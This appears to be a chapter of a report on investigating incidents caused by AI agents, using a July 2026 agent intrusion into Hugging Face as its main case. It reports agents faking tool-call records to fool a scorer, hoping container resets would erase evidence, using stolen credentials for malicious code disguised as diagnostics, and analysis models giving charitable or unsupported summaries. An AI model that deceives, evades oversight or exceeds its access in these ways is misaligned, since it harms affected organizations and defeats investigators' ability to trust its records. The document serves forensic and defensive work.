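The recorder links the entries in a hash chain and groups every 100 of them into a Merkle tree. It then chains the trees with R(t) = H(M(t), R(t−1)), where H is a hash function and M(t) is the root of batch *t*, so a missing batch breaks the chain. It publishes each R(t) on a public blockchain, a shared database that many independent parties keep copies of. The operator keeps the contents and encrypts each entry with a separate key. If an auditor needs three entries out of 1,000, the operator can release three keys and keep the rest private.

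The overhead is low. Recording an entry took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. About one entry in 100 took around 30 milliseconds because the recorder also had to prepare a blockchain transaction. Publishing the hashes for 100,000 entries would cost $6,885 on the Ethereum blockchain, or $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. For 17,600 entries, which make 176 batches, it would cost about $1,200 on Ethereum or $0.40 on the cheaper network. The dollar figures combine measurements on a test network with assumed prices, which fluctuate.

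The design's developers tested it by tampering with a 10,000-entry log in ten places. The hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the last entry. Adding the Merkle trees detected tampering at all ten. An operator can also fork a log by keeping two versions and showing them to different people. Only the published hashes detected a fork, because each version is consistent by itself.

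These results mostly confirm what the mathematics predicts. They are weaker evidence of how the recorder would perform in a real incident, because nearly all the data was artificial, except for 38 actions from five coding runs by real agents. The tests also did not measure alternatives to a blockchain, such as a timestamping service. According to the design's own analysis, a blockchain is worth using mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on a neutral third party. Firms A and D already do business with each other and could agree on one, but OpenAI could not have made such an agreement with every organization its agents might reach.

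The batch size determines how much an intruder could rewrite before the recorder publishes the next hash. At one action per second, a batch of 100 actions fills in 100 seconds. The actions that Hugging Face recovered averaged one every 22 seconds, so a batch of that size would have stayed open for about 37 minutes. A recorder should therefore publish a hash at regular intervals, even if the batch is not full.

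*Agent Flight Recorder* acknowledges other limits. If an action bypasses the recorder, the log has no entry for it and no sign that one is missing. Once an intruder controls the recorder's machine, investigators cannot trust new entries. If the operator loses the contents of the log, the published hashes prove only that a log existed. A blockchain outage, or an operator that deliberately publishes hashes late, gives an intruder more time to rewrite recent entries.

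### Records that were false when written

A hash chain protects an entry only after the recorder has written it. If the entry was false, the chain protects the false version.

This problem arose in July 2026. METR found clear evidence in at least 96 of its transcripts, about 7%, that agents had altered tool-call records so that the transcript did not show what had happened. All the alterations were small tests and easy to spot. In one, a harmless command appeared to return a test word instead of its real output. The agents hoped to deceive a scorer, but it did not read their transcripts.

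The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the automated search that found the 96 transcripts missed several cases that METR discovered in other ways, and many transcripts were incomplete. METR looked for subtler or more extensive alterations and found none. It cannot rule them out, because a skilful alteration might not be detectable from the transcript. But if there were any, METR would have expected to see some cases between the crude tests and a perfect forgery.

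Agents often edited log files they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts METR read, because OpenAI recorded those by a separate mechanism. METR found no transcript in which an agent had managed to change an earlier entry. Keeping the recorder out of the agents' reach therefore seems to have protected entries it had already saved, but it did not protect results before they reached the recorder.

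The same distinction would matter in court. A qualified person could truthfully certify under Rule 902(13) that a system saved every result it received, and the other side could still object that some of the results were false.

### Comparing independent records

Organizations can guard against falsified records by logging each action in places that the agent cannot influence. The sandbox's host machine can log which programs ran, a network proxy can log which requests left, and the receiving organization can log what arrived. An agent that falsified a result inside its sandbox would also have to compromise those systems to make all the records agree.

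Investigators can then compare the records. For the upload of the price list, they might find one of four combinations:

| Firm A's transcript | Firm D's storage log | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| An upload | The same file at the same time | The upload happened as recorded |
| An upload | Nothing | The upload failed, the transcript is false, or firm D's log is incomplete |
| Nothing | An upload from firm A's account | A script made a request that the transcript does not show, part of the transcript is missing or false, or somebody else used the account |
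| An upload | A file with a different hash | Something changed the file on the way, or one of the records is wrong |

They need to compare the transcript and firm D's log in both directions. They can find false claims by looking up every upload from the transcript in the log. To find actions that the transcript omits, they have to look up every logged upload in the transcript.

The host's log may be the only check on actions that never reach another organization, such as reading a file inside the sandbox. *Agent Flight Recorder* suggests running the software that handles tool calls in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement of which program it is running. An outsider could then confirm that the operator was using an unmodified version of a published program. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, although an attacker might steal the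 signing key or find a weakness outside the protected part. The paper's prototype does not include a trusted execution environment.

### Estimating what is missing

An unaltered log can still be badly incomplete. The first 285 or so transcripts that METR studied contained only about 30% of the agents' activity. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. OpenAI later checked the set's coverage against about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack, and could trace only 25% of them to a transcript in the set. It then ran a simpler, broader search for any mention of the main message board's location.

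METR used this larger set to trace 99 of its 100 sampled messages to an agent, and 93 of them to the exact action. The agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, but their transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of it because many had gaps.

Machine resets caused some of the gaps. When an agent's container (the isolated environment in which it worked) was reset to an earlier state, the transcript lost the most recent activity, but messages already on the board survived. Using a separate method, METR estimated that resets had erased 3 to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. Some transcripts also seem to end too early. A few agents hoped that a reset would remove incriminating entries from their transcripts. METR saw no sign that any had managed this by 13 July, but a successful attempt would have erased some of the evidence that it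 happened.

A recorder outside the machine can preserve log entries through a reset by storing each one as soon as it arrives. If the machine were reset to an earlier point, the log would contain both continuations from that point, so investigators could still see actions that the reset had erased from the agent's memory. The recorder should also write a heartbeat, a short entry every minute or so that gives the number of the latest entry. Without heartbeats, investigators couldn't tell whether an hour without entries meant that the agent was idle or that the recorder had failed.

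The copy of the message board was incomplete as well. OpenAI estimates that the copy holds at least 95% of the unauthorized messages that agents exchanged through Artifactory. Agents also passed files through outside services, though METR believes that these carried only a small minority of the relevant communication. METR could decode 4,489 of the 5,855 files it identified on the board, or 77%.

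### What a sample can prove

The precision of an estimate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the board, so a sample of 100 is not too small just because the board has about 63,000 ordinary messages.

Suppose that investigators draw 100 messages at random and find every one in their transcripts. If the transcripts covered only 97% of the messages, the chance of this would be 0.97^100, or 4.8%, and with lower coverage it would be smaller still. The investigators can therefore say with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 97%. The same reasoning gives a minimum for other results:

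| Found in the sample | Minimum coverage, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 of 300 | 99% |
| 100 of 100 | 97% |
| 99 of 100 | 95% |
| 93 of 100 | 87% |

The last two rows match what METR found. METR's estimate of well over 95% for the agents is reasonable, but the sample alone guarantees only about 95% for the agents and about 87% for exact actions.

These minimums apply only to the kind of activity that investigators sampled. METR sampled ordinary messages on one board between 7 and 13 July, so the result does not cover shared files or agents that attacked Hugging Face without posting anything. Agents that posted more were also more likely to appear in the sample, and an agent that posted only once had about a one in 630 chance (100 / 63,000). METR's set could therefore lack many agents that posted only once, even though it contained the agents that posted 99 of the 100 sampled messages.

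Investigators could measure how much of the attack itself their records cover by sampling actions from another organization's records. For example, OpenAI could take 100 of the actions that Hugging Face recovered and look for each one in its own transcripts.

An investigator can estimate how many requests are missing from both of two incomplete logs by using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose that firm A's transcripts list 400 requests to firm C, firm C's log lists 380 from firm A, and 361 appear in both. Firm A's transcripts then contain 95% of the requests that firm C logged (361 / 380). If they also contain 95% of all the requests, the true total is about 421 (400 / 0.95). The two logs together list 419 different requests (400 + 380 − 361), so about two are missing from both.

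This estimate will be too low if the requests missing from one log also tend to be missing from the other. If a script sent requests through an outside relay, firm A's transcripts might not show them, and firm C would have logged them under the relay's address. The estimate would not include any of these requests. Investigators would need the relay's records to find them.

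## Using AI to read the logs, and checking its findings

By its third visit to OpenAI, METR had nearly complete transcripts, but far too many for its staff to read. If the roughly 1,300 transcripts averaged 5 million tokens, they contained about 4.9 billion words, assuming three quarters of a word per token. One person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 160 years to read them. At the highest rate OpenAI allowed METR, 400 million tokens a minute, an AI model could process the same text in about 16 minutes.

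The text is also hard to understand. The first message on the agents' main board was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The agent that wrote it wanted ideas because no other code used the output of the code it had to attack, which made its task impossible. A reader would need that agent's transcript to work this out.

### From raw logs to findings

Investigators who use AI to read logs usually work in five steps, as METR did:

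1. *Divide.* They cut the records into pieces that a model can read at once. METR used the context windows of the original runs.
2. *Classify.* A model searches each piece for a particular kind of behaviour. METR ran 12 such searches, for example for attacks on Hugging Face and for attempts to deceive humans. For each relevant entry, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote an explanation and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
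3. *Cluster.* They group related entries. A model sorted the board's messages into 56 kinds of work, which METR then combined into broader groups.
4. *Summarize.* AI agents read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, then write reports.
5. *Return to the raw entries.* People read the original text behind the findings they intend to use.

Dividing the records can hide a pattern that spans several pieces, so METR's analysis agents sometimes went back and read whole transcripts.

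Investigators can also use ordinary software to decide what to read first. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) reduce each run to a sequence of activities, such as searching or editing, and count which activities follow which. Their software builds this model in under a second. On the dataset where the method worked best, predictions based on the model's features ranked a failed run as more likely to have failed than a successful one 94% of the time. But the method doesn't show where a run went wrong, and a run in which the agent succeeds at something forbidden may not look like a failure.

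### Why Hugging Face ran its own model

Hugging Face used AI both to detect the July intrusion and to analyse it. For the analysis, it first tried leading commercial models, accessed through APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. According to Hugging Face, the safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

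Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Its analysis agents went through the full log of the attack to build a timeline, extract indicators, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. In the later timeline that Schneier quotes, the company says open-weight models, particularly GLM-5.2, also helped it decipher most of the payloads that the attacking agents had split up and encrypted.

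Investigators can check deciphered code fairly easily, because a wrong key almost always produces gibberish. A model's judgement that some activity was a decoy is harder to check, and the disclosure gives no error rate for such judgements.

Running the model on its own machines also let Hugging Face keep the attacker's data and the credentials in the logs inside the company. The company advised other organizations to choose and test such a model before an incident. It stressed that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models, and said it was sharing its experience with the providers.

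METR's investigators also ran into safeguards against hacking in their first requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI then let them use the model without those safeguards. METR calls this access crucial to its work. But OpenAI had invited METR and knew what it was investigating. A company under attack would need a provider to verify it within hours, so arranging access in advance would be safer.

### What METR's analysis agents got wrong

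METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free, over six days of work. That is roughly $300 per transcript, far more than it would cost to store one for years. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and often did not highlight the most important findings. At three minutes a page, reading a thousand pages would take one person 50 hours. METR did not have time to read much of the output from several searches, including one for large joint projects.

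METR did discover some of the errors:

- *Missing data*: an agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and METR did not notice for some time.
- *Invented differences*: another agent reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
- *Missed tampering*: an early search for deception did not find the altered tool-call records.
- *Confused categories*: a model could not reliably distinguish work on altering transcripts from work on tricking the scorer, so METR merged the two in its charts.

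Some summaries made the agents' behaviour look better than it was. One agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code, which it described as network diagnostics. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR had a second analysis agent review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. It reasoned that other agents had approved the submission and that, as far as the agent knew, the repository's owner might have approved it too.

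In another case, an agent chose a method because it would look "less suspicious". An analysis agent argued that this was not very concerning, because the first agent was only thinking of an automated filter. That explanation may be right, but METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. This bias is harder to correct than random mistakes, because having the same model read more transcripts does not cancel it out.

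GPT-5.6 Sol also had a conflict of interest, because some of the attacking agents had run on the same model. METR was relying on it to report misconduct by other runs of itself. METR worried that reading transcripts full of cooperation between agents might make the model more likely to collude with them. METR noticed no specific lies but was not confident that it would have detected any. Either an honest bias or deliberate deception could have produced the charitable summaries.

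METR could have reduced the conflict by using a model from another company. OpenAI might not have wanted to send confidential transcripts to a competitor, but it could have run an open-weight model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did.

METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that an investigation this large would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

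### Right answers without evidence

An AI model can also give an investigator a correct answer that the evidence does not support. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, tested how often this happens, using saved runs of agents doing tasks, such as paying a bill, for customers of a simulated bank. Before each tool call, the agents had to list the inputs they were relying on by identifier, such as "in-3".

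The researchers selected 96 runs without regard to whether anything had gone wrong in them, and 64 were suitable for the test. From each they took one action and one value, such as the account number for a payment. They then asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, three questions:

- Did the value appear in the customer's request?
- Which earlier records from outside the conversation contained it?
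- Which of those records did the agent cite?

In one run, the agent read a bill, sent money to the account number on it, and cited "in-3". The log shows that the number appeared in the bill. An investigator needs a table linking identifiers to records to show that "in-3" meant the bill. Without the table, the right answer to the third question is that the evidence is insufficient. Sonnet correctly named the bill both with and without the table, but it was guessing when it didn't have the table.

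Yun and colleagues gave each model every case under four conditions, with or without the table and with either the original identifiers or meaningless replacements. They worked out the correct answers mechanically from the full records. In 28 of the 64 cases, nobody could answer the third question without the table. With the original identifiers, the results for those cases were:

| Answers in the 28 cases | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
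|---|---|---|
| No table: correctly said the evidence was insufficient | 7 | 2 |
| No table: gave an unsupported answer | 21 | 26 |
| Unsupported answers that happened to be right | 12 | 22 |
| With the table: gave a correct, supported answer | 21 | 24 |
| With the table: gave an unsupported answer | 5 | 4 |

In all 64 cases, Sonnet correctly identified every earlier record that contained the value, even without the table, so finding the value was not its problem. An ordinary accuracy score would have hidden the guessing, because the table raised the number of Sonnet's answers that matched the full record only from 46 to 49. The number justified by the evidence Sonnet had been given rose from 26 to 49.

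Replacing the identifiers with meaningless ones did not reliably stop the models from guessing. Luna's unsupported answers fell from 21 to 14, while Sonnet's stayed at 26. A simple program without AI, which matched values and looked up identifiers, gave the justified answer in all 64 cases under every condition. Investigators should use such programs when exact matching can answer the question, and keep AI models for questions that require interpretation.

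The percentages may not apply to other investigations. The cases came from only 13 tasks, and the researchers removed the table on purpose, so the study does not show how often real logs lack one. The researchers also turned off reasoning in both models, and a model that reasons first might guess less.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Investigators may also ask a model where a run first went wrong. Researchers test how well models do this on failed runs in which people have marked the decisive step. In an example from *DeFA* (2026), one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another compares two rankings at step 16, and step 19 outputs the resulting count. The correct answer is step 16. *DeFA*'s method is to check whether correcting a step and continuing from there would have turned the failure into a success.

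*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes step accuracy, which requires a model to identify the exact step, from agent accuracy, which requires only the right agent. An agent may act many times in a run, so a model can name the right agent and still choose the wrong step.

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, popularized the task, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes even leading models' early step accuracy on it as miserable. More recent results depend heavily on the kind of run:

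| Benchmark | Errors | Average steps per run | Best exact-step score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongRCA Bench | Natural | 156 | 24.1% |
| TraceElephant | Natural | 27 | 27.1% |
| CatchBench | Natural | 9 | 37.5% |
| Who&When Pro | Inserted by researchers | 6 | 88.5% |

The first score comes from *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Its new method scored nearly twice the 13.2% of the best existing method tested. It named the responsible agent in 51.1% of runs, but always guessing the agent most often responsible in each type of task would have scored 40.3%. All these results used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so a stronger model might do better.

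The other three scores come from *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its method learns from labelled failures which words and fragments of text tend to mark the decisive step, without using a language model. On CatchBench, the right step was among its first three choices 77.8% of the time, which could give an investigator a useful shortlist. However, the runs were so short that three random choices would have included the right step 34.6% of the time.

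People also find the task difficult. When two annotators in Zhang and colleagues' study marked the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs differed by more than 20 steps. Some of these disagreements may have no correct resolution. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that one failed run can have several plausible decisive steps, depending on what a good strategy would have been. In the price-list example, one investigator might blame the agent for not checking firm D's folder before it wrote the script, and another might blame the rule that approved uploads automatically. Investigators should therefore have the AI model list the plausible steps with its reasons, and should not present its first choice as the cause.

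### A pointer to the raw entries for every finding

Wang and colleagues conclude from their survey that claims based on agent logs need supporting evidence and a way to validate them. The simplest way to provide both is to make the model attach the relevant log entries to each finding. For the price-list run, a finding might look like this:

```json
{
  "claim": "The script contained the exchange rate that firm C returned",
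  "status": "supported",
  "entries": [
    {"run_id": "A-2026-11-12-0417", "step": 1, "field": "result", "text": "1.0837"},
    {"run_id": "A-2026-11-12-0417", "step": 2, "field": "arguments", "text": "1.0837"}
  ],
  "evidence_version": "sha256:8f3c..."
}
```

A program can confirm that both entries exist and contain the number. The status field should also allow "insufficient evidence", so that the model can answer without guessing. The last field identifies the version of the transcript that the model read, because a later version may contain additional evidence.

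This check would expose an invented entry, but it would not detect when a real entry fails to support the claim, which was the problem with Sonnet's guesses about citations. It also cannot reveal events that the model never reported, or show that an agent falsified an entry.

### Known facts planted in the data

Investigators can measure how much a model misses by planting events in a copy of the records and counting how many it reports. If they add an unauthorized upload to 50 transcripts and the model finds 45, it has caught 90% of the planted uploads. They should also ask some questions whose answers aren't in the records, to see whether the model reports that the answers are missing. The copy must stay separate from the evidence, or somebody may later mistake a planted event for a real one.

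Duan and colleagues' results suggest this test can be too easy. Their method found 88.5% of inserted errors but only 27.1% and 37.5% of natural ones. The benchmarks differ in other ways, but the method still found about 87% of inserted errors when the researchers masked the content words and withheld the task descriptions. The inserted errors may therefore have a recognizable form that natural errors lack.

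Investigators can test the model better with real events that they have already confirmed by other means. METR knew from other evidence that the agent that started the message board had altered its tool-call records, so when METR later searched for tampering, it could tell that the search had missed a case. Neither kind of test shows whether the model would find a type of event that nobody has thought of.

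### A second model from another company

A second model can catch errors specific to the first, and it reduces the conflict of interest when the first model was involved in the incident. It should work from the raw records, because it may repeat the first model's mistakes if it sees that model's summary. Another run of the same model is a weaker check. METR's second analysis agent was even more charitable about the malicious code than the first.

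Models from different companies can make the same mistake. In Yun and colleagues' study, Luna gave 12 unsupported answers that happened to be right, and Sonnet gave the same unsupported answer in 11 of those cases. An investigator who treated agreement as confirmation would have accepted all 11. Disagreement between models is more useful because it shows which findings a person needs to examine.

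Both models may also be vulnerable to malicious instructions in the logs. If the original agent read a document containing such instructions, the models that later read it as evidence could follow them. Analysis models should therefore not have tools that could change the records or send them elsewhere.

### Human review of a random sample

People should review a random sample of the model's findings to see how often they are wrong. They should also review a separate sample of passages where the model reported nothing, to see how often it misses something. Reviewers should reach their own conclusions before they see the model's, since a fluent summary could influence them.

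Checking a random sample of passages works well for common errors but poorly for rare ones. Reviewers have to sample because a single 5-million-token transcript would take about 250 hours to read. If investigators divided 1,300 such transcripts into passages of 10,000 tokens, they would have 650,000 passages. Reading 100 of them would take about 50 hours and give a one in 6,500 chance of including any particular passage. If only one agent had considered warning a human, the sample would almost certainly miss it. Investigators therefore also need to read every passage behind their most serious findings.

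Two people should review at least some of the same passages, because one person's reading may not be reliable either. Zhang and colleagues had two experts resolve disagreements between annotators, and removed 60 of 1,200 runs, some of them because of ambiguity nobody could resolve. Investigators cannot leave out an ambiguous part of an incident, so they should report both readings and explain which further records could show which is correct.

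## Getting records from other organizations

When the available logs fit two explanations of an incident, the records that could show which is right often belong to another organization. Firm D can ask firm A for its transcript, but firm A may refuse, and firm D has no agreement with firm B. In July 2026, Hugging Face recovered some logs from the sandbox on Modal, and OpenAI later volunteered a lot of information, but other affected organizations may get neither.

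### How investigators traced a stolen Microsoft key

A 2023 intrusion by human hackers raised the same problem. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which several investigators link to China, had obtained one of the keys Microsoft used to sign the tokens that prove a user has logged in. With the stolen key, the group could forge tokens and read email at 22 organizations and in 503 related personal accounts. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes what each party could see. The board was a US panel of government officials and company experts that studied major incidents.

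The US State Department was the first to notice the intrusion, on 15 June 2023. Its analysts had written an alert, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, that used a log of every access to a mailbox. Microsoft supplied this log only with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had. The alert had given false alarms before, but the analysts investigated and told Microsoft on 16 June.

The State Department's log showed that somebody was reading its email but not how they got in. Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or compromised devices. On 26 June it discovered that the intruder's tokens were signed with a Microsoft key issued in 2016. Only Microsoft could identify most of the other victims.

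Those victims had much less evidence. Microsoft told the Commerce Department on 23 June that the group had accessed its data two days earlier, but logs that Microsoft supplied later put the first access on 6 June. Microsoft also switched on the premium log for Commerce, but this recorded only new activity. Commerce received part of the older data and could not complete its own assessment. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre could not verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity, because the British victims lacked the log too. It spent two days collecting victims' devices to test a theory based on Microsoft's early advice, but the theory was wrong.

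On 21 June, five days after the State Department contacted Microsoft, the US government used legal process to get a copy of the disk of the attackers' rented server from the company that hosted it. The State Department analysed the copy and found another of its own compromised accounts.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, then imitated the intrusion with its own tokens. It concluded that the group could not have read mail this way without leaving entries in the mailbox log. So if a customer had a complete log with no such entries, that was good evidence that nobody had used this method on its mailboxes.

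Microsoft had no logs that showed how or when the group stole the key, and it investigated 46 hypotheses. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails. It soon realized that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct the announcement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Cyber Safety Review Board. When the review ended, Microsoft still did not know how the group had got the key or whether the group had taken other keys.

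The board recommended that cloud companies give every customer free logs of access to its data and keep them for at least six months. For signing keys, it recommended keeping access logs for as long as a key was in use and at least two years afterwards. Microsoft had already begun to include the mailbox log in cheaper licences, and it raised the default retention period for standard customers from 90 to 180 days.

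### Why organizations hold records back

An organization may fear liability. If firm A's transcript shows that an employee ignored a warning, firm D could use it in a lawsuit, so firm A's lawyers would probably advise against handing it over voluntarily.

*Legal privilege* protects confidential communications with lawyers and many documents prepared for a lawsuit. When the Cyber Safety Review Board asked Microsoft about correcting its announcement, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would disclose privileged information. Companies often hire forensic investigators through a law firm so that the findings will be privileged. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed practitioners for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* and found that lawyers sometimes told investigators not to write a report. But an ordinary log does not become privileged just because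 a lawyer has read it. Firm D may therefore have more success asking for the logs than for firm A's analysis of them.

Developers also want to protect *trade secrets*. From METR's report, OpenAI removed details about how it had trained and used its internal model, and it limited the publication of raw reasoning traces, because competitors could learn from both.

*Customers' privacy* can prevent a company from sharing records even when it is willing to help. Storm-0558 had broken into some government employees' personal accounts, but legal restrictions initially prevented Microsoft from giving those employees' names to their employers. Microsoft suggested that the government get a warrant.

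Finally, disclosure can harm *security*. Agent transcripts may contain working credentials or describe unrepaired flaws. An organization may also wait because it is unsure of its findings. Microsoft was reluctant to share data with CISA until it knew more about the cause. Its reluctance was understandable, but it left other investigators without information when they needed it.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company's reason for withholding records is good or merely convenient. They can at least ask the company to list what it has withheld and give a reason for each item, as parties to US lawsuits do with privileged documents.

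### Voluntary exchange and contracts

Exchanging indicators is usually the quickest way to connect two investigations. It worked within a day in July because OpenAI offered Hugging Face the exposed credentials to help it protect itself, before either company knew that the incidents were linked. Security teams often label such information with the Traffic Light Protocol, which sets out how far a recipient may share it. If firm D marked a list of addresses "amber", firm A could pass it to the staff and clients who needed it but could not publish it. The label relies on trust and has no legal force by itself.

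Developers can also publish transcripts as well as indicators. Anthropic released the transcript of the run in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package, so that others could build on its analysis. Outsiders can now check Anthropic's interpretation against the agent's recorded actions. OpenAI would find it harder to publish its transcripts because it has more than a thousand that contain another company's data.

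Organizations that work together can agree on access before anything goes wrong. Firm D could make its shared folder available to firm A's agents on these terms:

- Firm A reports a suspected incident within 72 hours.
- On request, it preserves the records of any run that touched firm D's systems.
- It supplies the times, addresses, credential fingerprints and tool calls that concern firm D.
- It requires the same help from its own suppliers, including firm B.

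The last term matters because firm D cannot enforce a contract it did not sign. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, already requires some financial firms to arrange part of this. Their contracts with technology suppliers must oblige the supplier to help with incidents, free or at a price set in advance.

An organization that never dealt with the operator can't rely on a contract to get records. The German wiki's owner, for example, had no agreement with OpenAI that would have given them access to the company's logs.

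### Preservation requests and court orders

An affected organization's most urgent task may be to stop others from deleting records. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act lets government authorities order an online service to preserve records for 90 days and renew the order once for another 90. This gives the authorities time to get the court order or warrant they need to obtain the records.

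A company can only ask other organizations for their records. If firm D writes to firm A that it may sue, firm A generally has a duty under US law to keep relevant evidence, and a court can penalize it for losing electronic records. Firm B is not a party to the dispute and usually has no such duty until a court orders it to help. By then, it may have deleted its connection logs on its normal schedule.

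Firm D may not know whom to sue. US courts allow lawsuits against unnamed defendants, and firm D could ask the court for a subpoena requiring firm B to identify its customer. English courts can make a similar order against a company that was innocently involved in someone else's wrongdoing. However, the US Stored Communications Act generally prevents hosting and communications services from disclosing the contents of customers' messages or files in response to a private party's subpoena. Firm D would therefore have to get the transcript from firm A, once it knew firm A's name.

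Police and prosecutors can get more records, as they did with Storm-0558's server, but their powers depend on a suspected crime. Unauthorized access is usually criminal only if somebody acted intentionally, so when an agent breaks into a system against its operator's wishes, no person may have committed a crime. Prosecutors can investigate while the intruder is unknown, as it was when Hugging Face went to law enforcement. Once they identify the operator and conclude that nobody intended the intrusion, they may have no grounds to demand further records. An affected organization therefore can't rely on a criminal investigation to answer its technical questions.

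### Requests across borders

If firm B is in another country, investigators may have to ask that country's authorities for help under a treaty. The European Commission has estimated that this takes ten months on average, and many logs would be gone by then.

The EU e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, provides a faster route for criminal cases. An authority in one participating country can send an order directly to a service provider's representative in another. All member states except Denmark take part. Providers based outside the EU are covered if they offer services in the EU, and they must appoint a representative there to receive orders.

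With a *European Production Order*, the authority obtains data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. With a *European Preservation Order*, it can stop the provider from deleting data for 60 days, plus another 30 if necessary. A prosecutor can order the release of a customer's name for any criminal offence. A judge has to approve an order for the contents of files or most records of network traffic, and the offence must normally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years or be on a list that includes attacks on computer systems. A provider that fails to comply can be fined up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover.

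In the price-list incident, a prosecutor could use the regulation to get firm B's customer and connection records if a crime was suspected. Firm D could not issue an order itself. The regulation covers communications services, internet address and domain services, and services that store or process data for users where storage is a defining part of the service. A cloud host would normally qualify, but it is less clear whether a company that only provides access to an AI model would.

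The regulation also does not remove conflicts with foreign law. An American provider may object that US law forbids it to disclose a message's contents to a foreign authority, and a court in the issuing country then has to decide whether to uphold the order. In civil cases, a foreign litigant can ask a US court to order a person or company in its district to supply evidence, but the judge has discretion to refuse.

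### What incident-reporting laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents". Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, summarizes the duties in California's SB 53. The reporting rules in New York's RAISE Act are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), and those in Illinois are in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act sets a separate reporting duty for providers of high-risk systems.

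| Law | Normal deadline | Recipient | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has enough facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | A state office | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours after the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | From 1 January 2027 |
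| EU AI Act, Article 73 | At most 15 days after the provider becomes aware; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread incidents or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authorities | In practice, when the postponed high-risk rules apply |

In all three states, a developer has only 24 hours to warn a suitable authority about an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

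In New York and Illinois, the developer only has to report the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. None of the three reporting duties requires it to hand over transcripts or notify the organizations its agent reached. Those organizations cannot get the reports through public records requests either. According to CalMatters (2025), even California's legislators and governor may receive versions from which companies have removed trade secrets.

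The July intrusion may not have been reportable. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the definition that the three states share. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that, outside a test designed to produce this behaviour, deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Catastrophic here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

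Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later found that agents had altered tool-call records to fool a scorer, which makes the deception part of the definition easier to meet. It is still hard to show that an intrusion that injured nobody increased catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside California's rules, the only ones of the three then in force. State senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered it. California's governor vetoed that bill in 2024, and OpenAI, which had opposed it, now wants SB 53 strengthened.

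A developer that breaks these laws can be fined, but the affected organization cannot sue it under the New York or Illinois acts. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives New York's maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. IRMI, an insurance publisher, notes that only the state can enforce the act. Carahsoft, a technology supplier, describes the same penalties and limit on enforcement in Illinois. An affected organization could still sue on other grounds, such as negligence.

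The European rules go further in some respects. Article 73 requires the provider to investigate the incident, cooperate with the authorities, and inform them before changing the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes. This gives the authorities a chance to secure evidence such as the storage of the compromised Artifactory server, which OpenAI preserved on its own initiative in early July. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, which would normally exclude a research model being tested inside a company.

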